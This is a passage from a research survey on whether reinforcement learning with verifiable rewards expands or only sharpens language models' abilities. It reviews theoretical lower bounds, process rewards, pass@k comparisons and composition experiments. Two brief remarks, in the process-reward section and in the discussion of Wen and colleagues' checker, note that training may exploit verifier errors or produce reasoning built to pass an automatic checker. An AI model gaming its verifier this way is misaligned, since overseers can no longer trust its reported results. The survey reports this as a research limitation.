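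A learner that samples only from its current policy may need a number of reward checks that grows with C. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* for Online DPO, which draws pairs of responses from the current model and trains it to prefer the better one. Their example has no prompts and only two possible responses, and the base model rarely produces the better one. With β = 0.01, Online DPO has a fixed chance of staying far from the best policy for 134,000 rounds. The theorem does not cover GRPO, but GRPO also explores only by sampling from its current policy.

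### Saving checks without saving samples

A learner can need far fewer checks if results on some responses indicate how good others are. Foster and colleagues study this in a linear softmax model, where d numbers, called features, describe each response to a prompt. The features φ stay fixed, and training changes only their weights θ:

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) exp(θ · φ(x, y) / β)

They assume that some choice of weights gives the best policy, which implies that the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt is a weighted sum of the differences in their features. If one feature adds 0.3 to the reward and another adds 0.4, a response that has both features scores 0.7 more than one that has neither. The learner can work this out without trying a response that has both.

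XPO, a method from Xie and Foster's group, uses this structure to explore. Each policy implicitly predicts high rewards for the responses it makes much more likely than the base model does. After a few comparisons, many policies still fit the results. XPO adds a term to the DPO objective that favours policies giving little probability to the responses already drawn from the base model, and so predicting high rewards for other responses. As in UCB, the learner then tries a response with a high predicted reward and either earns a high reward or finds out that the prediction was wrong.

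For linear softmax models, XPO comes within ε of the best policy after at most about d²/ε² checks, ignoring constants and logarithms. This bound doesn't depend on the coverage coefficient. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, it is about 10,000 checks.

The difficulty is computation. The extra term makes the objective non-convex, so a standard optimiser can get stuck before it finds the policy that the theorem requires. Foster and colleagues then proved that no algorithm in their framework can avoid the cost of poor coverage altogether. An algorithm that must handle coefficients up to C has to sample a number of responses of at least the order of

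min(e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C)

unless it checks at least an eighth of all possible responses. The count includes responses that the algorithm samples but never sends to the verifier. With β = 0.05 and d = 8,000, the first two terms are both about 22,000. Constants aside, a coefficient of 1,000 then means at least 1,000 samples and a coefficient of a million means at least 22,000.

The proof uses a problem with a single good response, which the base model rarely produces. Other policies in the class also rarely produce it unless their weights point almost exactly in the right direction. The learner can either search for that direction, which takes a number of tries exponential in d, or sample from the base model until the good response appears, which takes about C draws.

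### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues' own algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few checks and runs in time polynomial in C and the other quantities. It works in two phases.

In the first, the base model generates many pairs of responses. The algorithm sends a pair to the verifier only if the difference between the two responses' features is unlike the differences it has already checked. It measures this with a formula much like Tuyls and colleagues' novelty bonus. The checked pairs form a "spanner", a small set that is enough to estimate the rewards of most responses the best policy would produce. The size of the spanner does not grow with the number of pairs the model generates.

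In the second phase, the algorithm fits the weights to the rewards seen so far and uses them to predict the rewards of new responses. It draws candidates from the base model and accepts each with a probability proportional to exp(predicted reward / β). Where the spanner provides too little information, the algorithm ignores the prediction, because a large overestimate could make it reject almost every other candidate. It checks the accepted response, refits the weights and repeats.

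The number of checks is on the order of d² / (β min(ε, β)) for rewards between 0 and 1, and does not depend on C. But the guarantee on computation is far from practical. With d = 10 and β = ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 10,000 checks and 10^10 × C sampled responses, ignoring constants and logarithms. Even for C = 100, that is a trillion responses. This figure is an upper bound, so the algorithm may need far fewer.

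The result is also a search procedure rather than an ordinary trained model. Even after learning, it may need around C samples from the base model for each answer.

Foster and colleagues show that a better training objective cannot remove the need for something like this search. Methods such as XPO choose weights by minimising an objective and then sample from the resulting policy. No such method can guarantee both few checks and a polynomial running time. The result assumes the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve, even for algorithms that make random choices.

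The proof encodes a logic problem in the features. Almost every policy gives nearly all its probability to one useless response. The exceptions are policies whose weights satisfy a large share of the problem's conditions, so finding a policy that explores usefully would solve the problem. SpannerSampling doesn't need to find such a policy because it filters responses from the base model.

Using fewer checks is worthwhile mainly when each check takes a lot of resources, because the model still has to write all the candidates. The same is true of Tuyls and colleagues' method for choosing responses.

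### The base model barrier

The coverage coefficient depends on the worst prompt, so one very hard problem can make it very large. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, instead study how far training can reduce the average error over prompts. They assume that each prompt has exactly one correct response of N tokens from a vocabulary of k tokens. They also assume that the features again stay fixed and that some setting of the weights scores each correct next token higher than any alternative by a margin of at least γ.

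Their likelihood quantile describes how p varies from prompt to prompt under the base model:

Q(ε) = sup{α : P(p ≤ α) ≤ ε}

Roughly, a share ε of the prompts have a success probability p below Q(ε). Suppose p is 0.1 on 90% of prompts and 10^−20 on the other 10%, where the model does no better than random guessing with k = 10 and N = 20. Then Q(0.2) = 0.1 and Q(0.05) = 10^−20. A learner aiming for 20% error can ignore the hard prompts, but one aiming for 5% error cannot.

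The upper bound comes from a version of policy gradient that first tries the current policy on each prompt. If that attempt fails, it makes up to min(1/Q(ε), k^N) further attempts from an equal mixture of the base model and random guessing. To reach an expected error of ε, it needs about

[min(1/Q(ε), k^N) + 1/ε] / γ²

reward checks, ignoring logarithms and a slight adjustment to ε. The matching lower bound is of the order of

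1 / (Q(ε) γ²)

checks for every learner, on some problems that meet the assumptions. In the example, leaving out the factor 1/γ², the upper bound is 15 checks for an error of 20% and about 10^20 for an error of 5%.

Two base models with the same average error can therefore need very different numbers of checks to improve. One with 10% error might solve every prompt 90% of the time, in which case Q(0.01) = 0.9 and RLVR can easily reduce the error to 1%. Another might solve 90% of prompts every time but have only a 10^−20 chance of solving each of the others. Reducing its error to 1% could take around 10^20 checks.

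Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, for any supervised method of training the base model, some problems produce the second kind. With n labelled examples, a good method reaches an error of about 1/(γ²n). For any target error below roughly that level, Q is no better than random guessing on some distribution of prompts. They call this result the base model barrier. With outcome rewards alone, getting far below the base model's error can take a number of checks that is exponential in the length of the response. Adding labelled examples would be much more efficient, because the supervised method needs only about twice as many to halve its error.

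They illustrated this with a small linear model that writes responses of 128 tokens. The prompts came from 32 clusters, and the base model's chance of success was below 10^−12 at the centres of four of them. After 4,000 steps of policy gradient with outcome rewards, the chance of success at those four centres was still practically zero, although it had risen in other clusters.

The choice of base model matters because so much depends on coverage. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure coverage by the share of responses from a target distribution that are at least N times less likely under the model than under the target. They prove that keeping this share low is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and returns the best one, to work. For GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. They also found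 that, on a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse during pretraining even as the usual measure of progress, how well the model predicts text on average, kept improving. A developer who picks the best predictor may therefore pick a worse starting point for RLVR.

### Feedback after every step

A lock with 20 dials of ten digits each has 10^20 combinations. A thief may have to try them all if the only feedback is whether the lock opens, but needs at most 200 tries if each dial clicks at the right digit.

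Process rewards work like the clicks. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's version, the learner can check after each token whether everything so far is correct. If a complete response fails, the algorithm starts again and samples candidates for the first token until one passes, then moves on to the second. The number of checks is now about

[N × min(1/Q_token(ε), k) + 1/ε] / γ²

where Q_token is the likelihood quantile for the hardest token in each response, given that all the earlier tokens are correct. In the worst case, process rewards replace the factor k^N with Nk. For a response of 20 tokens, the main factors are as follows, leaving out γ, logarithms and the 1/ε term:

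| Chance of each correct token | Outcome rewards | Process rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (random guessing, k = 10) | 10^20 | 200 |
| 0.5 | about 1,000,000 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 22 |

If the base model is already good at a problem, process rewards don't reduce the number of checks needed. The case for them is strongest when the model often gets the next step right but almost never completes the whole solution. In the experiment with 32 clusters, process rewards raised the average chance of success at the four centres where outcome rewards had failed.

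Exact process rewards are a strong assumption, however, because they let the learner uncover the entire correct response by testing one token at a time. The learner then effectively has an answer key, and the remaining problem is ordinary supervised learning. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn accurate process rewards efficiently. A learned process reward would also make errors that training could exploit, as it does with other verifiers.

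Outcome rewards can be enough under a different assumption. Foster and colleagues define a token-level coverage coefficient, which compares the best policy with the base model one token at a time. For responses of H tokens, it can be as low as 2 when the coefficient for whole responses is 2^H, which is about a million at H = 20. They give an algorithm that restarts from partial responses and learns the last step first, then works backward. The resources it needs depend on the token-level coefficient, even though it checks only finished responses.

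For this to work, a simple weighted sum of the fixed features must indicate how promising each partial response is. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu do not assume this, so the two results are compatible. Foster and colleagues assume that the model's features already contain the information about partial responses that process rewards supply from outside.

### Losing coverage during training

Training can be very slow even when the base model has good coverage. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure coverage as the average over prompts of 1/π(best responses), the expected number of attempts needed to produce any of the best responses. They constructed a problem where this number is at most 6 for the base model, but the plain policy gradient takes exponentially many steps to get close to the best policy. The average reward rises at first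 because the model shifts towards decent responses, but the best one becomes extremely rare, and the reward then stays flat for a long time. This happens even without sampling noise, and a penalty for drifting from the base model does not prevent it.

This exact failure cannot happen on a single prompt with rewards of 0 and 1, because the average reward then equals p. It requires graded rewards, such as the share of tests a program passes. With several prompts, though, coverage can worsen while the average reward rises. If p goes from 0.5 to 0.9 on one prompt and from 0.1 to 0.01 on another, the average reward rises from 30% to 45.5%, but the average number of attempts needed rises from 6 to about 51.

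The proposed remedy is to use a strong penalty but regularly reset its reference point to the current model. Each stage then makes a small, safe improvement, and the improvements add up. For linear softmax models, Huang and colleagues prove that simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with these resets reach near-optimal reward, and that the number of samples needed grows only in proportion to the base model's coverage measure. The resets therefore make good use of responses the base model can already find, but finding a response with a one-in-a-trillion probability would still take too many samples to be practical.

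### How far do the assumptions hold?

Foster and colleagues, like Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, study models with fixed features, which amounts to training only the last layer of a network. Foster and colleagues defend this as a starting point by citing evidence that fine-tuning often changes a large model's features very little. Nguyen and colleagues found that a linear formula closely matched several models trained with RLVR, which offers some further support. But ordinary RLVR can update every layer, and a long run may change the features enough to connect problems that were unrelated at the start. Foster and colleagues say that extending their work to nonlinear models is perhaps the most important question they leave open, and that it is unclear how to handle transformers, the networks behind current language models.

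The lower bounds for linear models extend to general networks more easily than the algorithms do. A method that is efficient for every network must also be efficient for linear ones, so the lower bounds still hold in the worst case. But a particular network on a particular task may be much easier.

Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, show how much the representation of a problem can matter. Models usually see everything they have written so far. In logic puzzles, Yuan and Xie instead gave the model only the current state, such as the positions of the boxes in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in both ways with the same reinforcement learning algorithm:

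| Puzzle | Full history | Current state |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 92.3% | 97.1% |
| Sokoban | 2.5% | 76.1% |
| Futoshiki | 0.2% | 75.0% |

The second version used a separately trained model to work out the state after each move, so the results do not contradict the lower bounds. But they suggest that some apparent limits of RLVR come from how the designer presents the problem. The approach is harder to apply to an open-ended proof, where it is less clear what the current state should contain.

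The assumption of one correct response per prompt is less realistic. A mathematics problem usually has many valid solutions, and each can be worded in many ways. If a million correct responses each have a probability of 10^−8, p is 1%, so successes are easy to find even though each particular response is extremely rare. The barrier theorem and its process rewards do not account for multiple correct responses, but the coverage coefficient can, because the best policy raises the probability of all equally rewarded responses by the same factor. A model can also correct a mistake later in the same response, so a wrong step need not make the rest of the solution worthless.

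Finally, these lower bounds describe the hardest problems that the assumptions allow. Both of Foster and colleagues' lower bounds use a single prompt, so they don't account for how practice on other problems might help. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's bounds involve many prompts, but they show only that there are some distributions on which every learner fails. On a more favourable distribution, skills learned on some problems can make a rare correct answer to another problem common before the model has ever sampled it, as in Huang, Wen and colleagues' theorem about short and long problems.

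## Do trained models solve problems their base models cannot?

In theory, practice on some problems can help a model solve others that it could not solve before, but the theorems do not show how often this happens in real training. Researchers test this by giving a trained model and its base model many attempts at each problem in the same set and comparing how many problems each model solves.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the comparison that most later studies respond to. They tested models that other groups had trained with RLVR against their base models. For mathematics, the base models were mainly pretrained Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The six mathematics test sets ranged from the grade-school problems of GSM8K to AIME 2024. The trained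 and base models received the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with up to 16,384 tokens per response. Each model attempted every problem 128 or 1,024 times, depending on the test set.

The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics test set. With 128 attempts, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points on Minerva, a set that includes many physics problems. Results were similar for programming problems and problems with images.

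The trained models also solved few problems that their base models did not. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues then used perplexity to test whether the base model might have written the trained model's responses. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probability to each token of a text. On two AIME problems, the trained model's responses had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more typical responses. This is weak evidence that the base model might have written the trained model's responses, because perplexity averages over all the tokens. A single token with a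 probability of one in a million raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token response by only about 1.4%, even if the whole solution depends on that token.

To see how the loss develops, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. They tested it on 821 similar problems and on MATH-500:

| Training steps | pass@1, similar problems | pass@256, similar problems | pass@1, MATH-500 | pass@256, MATH-500 |
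|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. In a comparison of six training algorithms, however, all six trained models solved more MATH-500 problems than the base model with 256 attempts per problem, by one to six problems out of 500.

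### Why the curves cross

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each in 2% of its attempts. Training raises the success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt, but it will never solve more than 50% of the problems, however many attempts it gets. Training can cause such a loss because it concentrates probability on methods that have already worked, and shared parameters can spread this effect to other problems.

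A real test cannot distinguish a success rate of zero from a very low one. If the trained model solved the second problem once in 1,000 attempts, its average pass@256 would be 61%, still far below the base model's, but it would almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 4,000 attempts. The same difficulty arises when a trained model seems to gain an ability. If training raises a success rate from 0.01% to 5%, the base model has only a 2.5% chance of succeeding in 256 attempts, while the trained model is practically certain to succeed. This would look like a new ability, although the base model could already solve the problem once in 10,000 attempts.

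### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model given many attempts can also get the right answer by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one.

Yue and colleagues read the correct responses to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, to check whether the reasoning was valid. On GSM8K, at least one response had valid reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could guess without reasoning. They then found valid reasoning for five of six problems for the base model, excluding one unclear case, and four of six for the trained model. Both models therefore solved most of these problems with valid reasoning at least once, but the AIME figures rest on very few problems.

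In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test to many more responses. Their measure, CoT-pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, and used an 8-billion-parameter language model to check each response several times.

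On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The lead was larger on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The lead was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, because the base model could also solve those problems properly with enough attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, and Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because its training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

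Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of responses to a problem reason correctly. Correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and incorrect reasoning 10% of the time, so the overall success rate is 26%. In a large group, GRPO gives responses with correct reasoning an average advantage of +1.46 and the others −0.36. They prove that correct reasoning becomes more common whenever it is more likely than incorrect reasoning to produce the right answer. The theorem applies to the problem being practised, so it does not guarantee improvement on new ones.

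This pressure stops once the model always gets a problem right, because a group of all-correct answers gives no training signal. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model after 400 steps answered many training problems correctly almost every time. Yet for the median such problem, only about 70% of the correct answers came with valid reasoning.

The main weakness of the AIME result is the automatic checker. Wen and colleagues inspected some of its decisions by hand but could not check every response. They acknowledge that the trained model may partly have learned to write reasoning in which this checker finds no errors.

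Programming problems make it less necessary to judge the reasoning, because a guessed program rarely passes a full set of tests. Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with its base model, which had already been trained on responses from DeepSeek's R1. The trained model had higher pass@k on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, with up to 1,024 attempts. A second trained model, Skywork-OR1, also stayed ahead of its base on the newest version they tested, entirely because of medium and hard problems. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite on LiveCodeBench with a 14-billion-parameter model whose base had also been trained on R1's responses. The outcome therefore seems to depend on the model and the training recipe, even within one kind of task.

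### Longer and more varied training

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that the runs they examined were too short and covered too few kinds of task. In 2025 Liu, Diao and colleagues introduced ProRL, which trains for longer on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it expands what a model can solve. Verma notes in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) that ProRL also resets the reference model periodically. These resets are similar to the remedy that Huang, Jiang and colleagues analysed in theory.

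The evidence from ProRL is mixed. Wen and colleagues point out that Liu and colleagues, who wrote the paper, found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. Wu and colleagues, working with four of the ProRL researchers, then made a broader comparison of RLVR models with their bases and found that, across models and test sets, more problems went from solved to unsolved than the reverse. In some models, token choices became more random while final answers became more uniform, so varied wording does not guarantee varied solutions.

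A run can also explore more broadly at each step. *BroRL* (2025) pursues the same goal as ProRL by increasing the number of rollouts per prompt. Yue and colleagues had tried a modest increase, from 8 to 32. Pass@128 improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. They could run only 220 steps at 32, so their experiment does not show what a much larger increase would do.

Help from a stronger model has a clearer effect. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Ordinary RLVR lowered their average pass@256 on three mathematics test sets by 0.5 points. In each of the proposed method's three rounds, the model attempts every training problem 256 times, learns from a teacher model's solutions to 20 problems (ten that it rarely solves and ten slightly too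 hard for it), and then trains with GRPO. This method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models.

Yue and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on R1's responses stayed well ahead of its base model at every number of attempts they tested. This gain cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because R1, as the teacher, supplies information that the base model may lack.

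### Finishing, reliability and reach

A trained model can also score higher because it finishes its answers more often. Models that write long reasoning sometimes reach the token limit before they answer, and an unfinished response scores zero. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RLVR models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with their base models, which all already wrote long reasoning. Each model gave eight responses to each problem at several token limits, including the limit used in its training.

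Yang divides the change in pass@1 into finishing, reliability and reach. Leaving reach aside for the moment, the other two parts are:

finishing = change in the share of responses that finish × trained model's accuracy when it finishes

reliability = share of the base model's responses that finish × change in accuracy on finished responses

Suppose the base model finishes 60% of its responses and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. The trained model finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 54%. Of the 24-point gain, 18 points (0.3 × 0.6) come from finishing more responses, and 6 points (0.6 × 0.1) come from getting a larger share of the finished responses right.

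Yang measures reach on problems where a model finished all eight responses and got every one wrong. Yang takes the trained model's score on the problems the base model failed this way and subtracts the base model's score on the problems the trained model failed this way. The subtraction is necessary because a model can easily fail all eight attempts at a problem it is able to solve.

At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in score came from models finishing within the limit. Much of this advantage disappeared when the base models were given more tokens. On problems where training had helped models finish within 4,000 tokens, the base models' score rose from 44% at that limit to 80% at 64,000 tokens, above the trained models' 68%.

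When each model had the token limit from its own training, the average gains on 300 physics problems were as follows, in percentage points:

| Trained models | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 whose base often ran out of tokens | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| 16 whose base nearly always finished | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| All 20 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

Reach added 0.3 points on average, and at most 2.1 points for any model on any of the four test sets, two in physics and two in mathematics.

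Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model seemed able to solve, and five of them (3.5%) held up. The base model had another 56 attempts at each of 121 of these problems and solved 87. When both models wrote new responses, the trained model was no longer the only one to solve another 22. In nine more, the models' answers differed only in form, which left three. Yang read the other 23 problems without further sampling, and two held up.

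The reliability gains also seem to come from steps that the base models could already produce. Yang took problems that the base model solved in one to four of eight attempts and the trained model solved more often. Yang then used a language model to identify the step that made the trained model's solution succeed and search for it in the base model's other responses. It found all 26 of the steps it identified. In 17 cases, the base model had written the step in wrong responses but had not carried it through.

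The definition of reach may miss some new abilities because it excludes problems that the base model never solved but on which it sometimes ran out of tokens. These problems account for about a tenth of the gain when the base model usually finishes its answers and a third when it often does not. Even with 64,000 tokens, the base models solved fewer than half of the excluded problems that the trained models solved. If Yang counted the ones the base models still could not solve as reach, the figure for ProRL v2, a later version of ProRL, would be 6.7 points, and the other models checked this way would stay below two.

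ProRL v2, which was trained for 3,000 steps on data that included science, produced two of the five solutions that held up. This is some evidence for the benefits of longer and more varied training. But across the 16 models with a known number of training steps, longer training was only weakly related to reach.

Two other models, QuestA and KnowRL, had trained with partial solutions or hints in their prompts. They had the highest reach on a harder set of 671 physics problems, but it was at most 1.8 points. In Yang's own small experiment, repeated practice on 60 hard physics problems raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on them from 10% to 28% but did not improve its results on other hard problems. That experiment was much shorter than the ProRL run, so longer training might still have wider benefits.

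These findings may not apply to models that have only been pretrained. The base models tested had already learned to write long reasoning, often from stronger models, which may have left less for RLVR to add.

### Smaller studies of sharpening

Several smaller studies from 2026 conclude that RLVR mostly sharpens what the base model can already do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. However, the researchers had chosen the problems using a single response from the base model, generated by always taking the most probable token. When the base model sampled normally, it solved them in 23.5% of its attempts, so most were probably well within its ability. The result is therefore weak evidence about problems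 that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts.

Verma tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 30 mathematics problems. RLVR raised pass@1 by 2.1 points, but the number of problems solved within 64 attempts fell from 20 to 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Verma cancelled a longer run because of this result, but noted that 30 problems is a small sample and that the test did not cover ProRL's recipe.

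Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested 13 versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model saved during a single training run. On GSM8K, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Pass@256, measured on 128 problems, rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of three problems. They also trained simple classifiers to detect planted arithmetic mistakes from the model's internal activity, and these worked about equally well on all 13 versions. This suggests that training did not change how the model represents such mistakes. The earliest version already had 200 steps of RLVR, so the study cannot show what the model was like before RLVR or whether those first steps added anything.

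### What pass@k can and cannot show

With a large k, pass@k depends mostly on whether a model's success rates are above a very low threshold. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes this visible with a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ from 0 to 1, with weights

k(1 − τ)^(k−1)

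At k = 256, 92% of the weight falls on values of τ below 1%. In the two-problem example, the base model covers both problems at τ = 1% and neither at τ = 50%. The trained model covers one at both levels. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting several values of k between 1 and 256, because pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions.

The most relevant value of k depends on whether the user can recognise a correct response. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can ask for 256 programs and keep one that passes. A model that answers a physics question correctly in 2% of its attempts has a pass@256 of 99%, but it is of little use to a student who cannot tell which of the 256 answers is right.

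A pass@k curve is also noisy at its largest k. Yue and colleagues drew exactly that many responses per problem, so at that point each problem counts as either solved or unsolved. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of solving it in a test of 256 attempts. Two such tests of the same model would give different results for that problem 47% of the time. On an AIME set, each such difference changes the score by 3.3 points.

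The comparison also depends on temperature, because training makes a model's outputs less random. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so lower randomness explains only part of the gap. The token limit can also put whichever model writes longer responses at a disadvantage. Yang therefore recommends setting the limit at least as high as it was in training and reporting how often each model finishes its responses.

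### Results from frontier systems

Most of these experiments use models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the strongest systems can now do far more. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported that they certified it as correct the day after its release ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026).

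Nobody had found a proof before, and no model could have memorised this one. So an AI system can help produce new mathematics, but a new proof can still consist of steps that a base model could have written. If a proof needs 1,000 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds more than once in three attempts. Sharpening that looks modest on short problems could therefore determine whether a model can complete a long proof.

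The proof also does not show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because pretraining, Alpöge's guidance and the amount of computation could all have helped. To isolate the effect of RLVR, a laboratory would have to give the base model the same guidance, tools and computation as the trained one.

Published comparisons of this kind cover less ambitious tasks. DeepSeek's researchers made one when they introduced GRPO in 2024. According to Yue and colleagues, it showed a similar pattern in pass@k for one model on two mathematics test sets. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports a larger comparison, using an NVIDIA model with 120 billion parameters. The researchers trained it separately on five sets of professional tasks, such as software engineering and reading charts, and compared each trained model with the original under the same software and settings.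 On AutomationBench, the pass rate rose from 14.8% to 27.5%.

The researchers also read responses to tasks that only the trained versions had solved. On chart questions, the original model had estimated close cases from the image, while the trained one wrote code to measure the marks. In long conversations, the trained model kept following earlier instructions, which the original tended not to do. These changes are useful, but a higher pass rate does not show whether the original model would have behaved the same way in a few of several hundred attempts.

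## When does training produce a new ability?

The makers of most released models do not disclose exactly what data they used for pretraining. If a model solves a problem after RLVR that its base model failed 256 times, RLVR may have taught it something new, or pretraining may have included similar problems and left the base model with a very low success rate. To separate the two explanations, researchers teach a model a known set of skills, exclude combinations of those skills from its training data, and then apply RLVR.

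### Composing known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 25 functions that change a string of letters. One function removes adjacent repeats, so it turns "hello" into "helo", and another doubles every letter. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model could not guess what they did. The researchers had the model solve problems with each function's definition in the prompt, then fine-tuned it on its correct answers with the definitions removed. The model learned to apply each function from its name alone.

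The next stage used reinforcement learning on problems that apply two functions in a row, with a reward only for the correct final string. The order of the functions matters, since removing repeats from "hello" and then doubling each letter gives "hheelloo", while doubling first and removing repeats last gives "helo". The test problems combined functions that the model had not practised during this stage.

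After practice on pairs of functions, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on problems with three functions and from 1% to 15% on problems with four. Practising single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on problems with three or more.

Supervised training on two-function problems did not work either. Yuan and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers to these problems, and accuracy with three functions improved by less than one point. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* similarly reports that, for a small model that rewrites strings of symbols, fine-tuning on correct answers helped early and then levelled off, while reinforcement learning kept improving the model.

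The model's mistakes suggest a reason. Before reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, more than half of its responses to three-function problems ignored the composition, for example by applying only one function. Afterwards, none did, and the most common mistake was getting one of the functions wrong. Reinforcement learning penalises responses that skip a function, whereas fine-tuning on correct answers never trains the model on them.

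On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead also grew with more attempts, from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, its lead shrank with more attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' comparisons of released models. Yuan and colleagues suggest that those comparisons found little new ability partly because the base models could already solve most of the test problems.

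Part of what the model learned carried over to Countdown, the game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. None of these models had reinforcement learning on Countdown itself:

| Supervised training | Reinforcement learning | Accuracy with three numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Strings and basic Countdown | None | 17% |
| Strings and basic Countdown | Single string functions | 20% |
| Strings and basic Countdown | Single string functions and pairs | 35% |
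| Strings only | Single string functions and pairs | Failed |

Practice at combining string functions helped the model combine arithmetic operations, but only if it already knew the basics of Countdown.

In other experiments too, practising skills separately was often not enough for models to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but almost always failed problems that needed two together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while practising individual skills helps less with combined tasks.

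Some combinations are harder to learn than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each Countdown solution as a tree of operations. The models learned to solve problems with more numbers than in training, and with tree shapes they had never practised. They mastered shallow, balanced trees, which split a problem into parts of similar size, before deep, lopsided ones.

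### When every step is easy but no solution appears

Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve some two-function problems before reinforcement learning, so training had successes to reinforce. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) used two measurements taken before training to study what happens without such successes.

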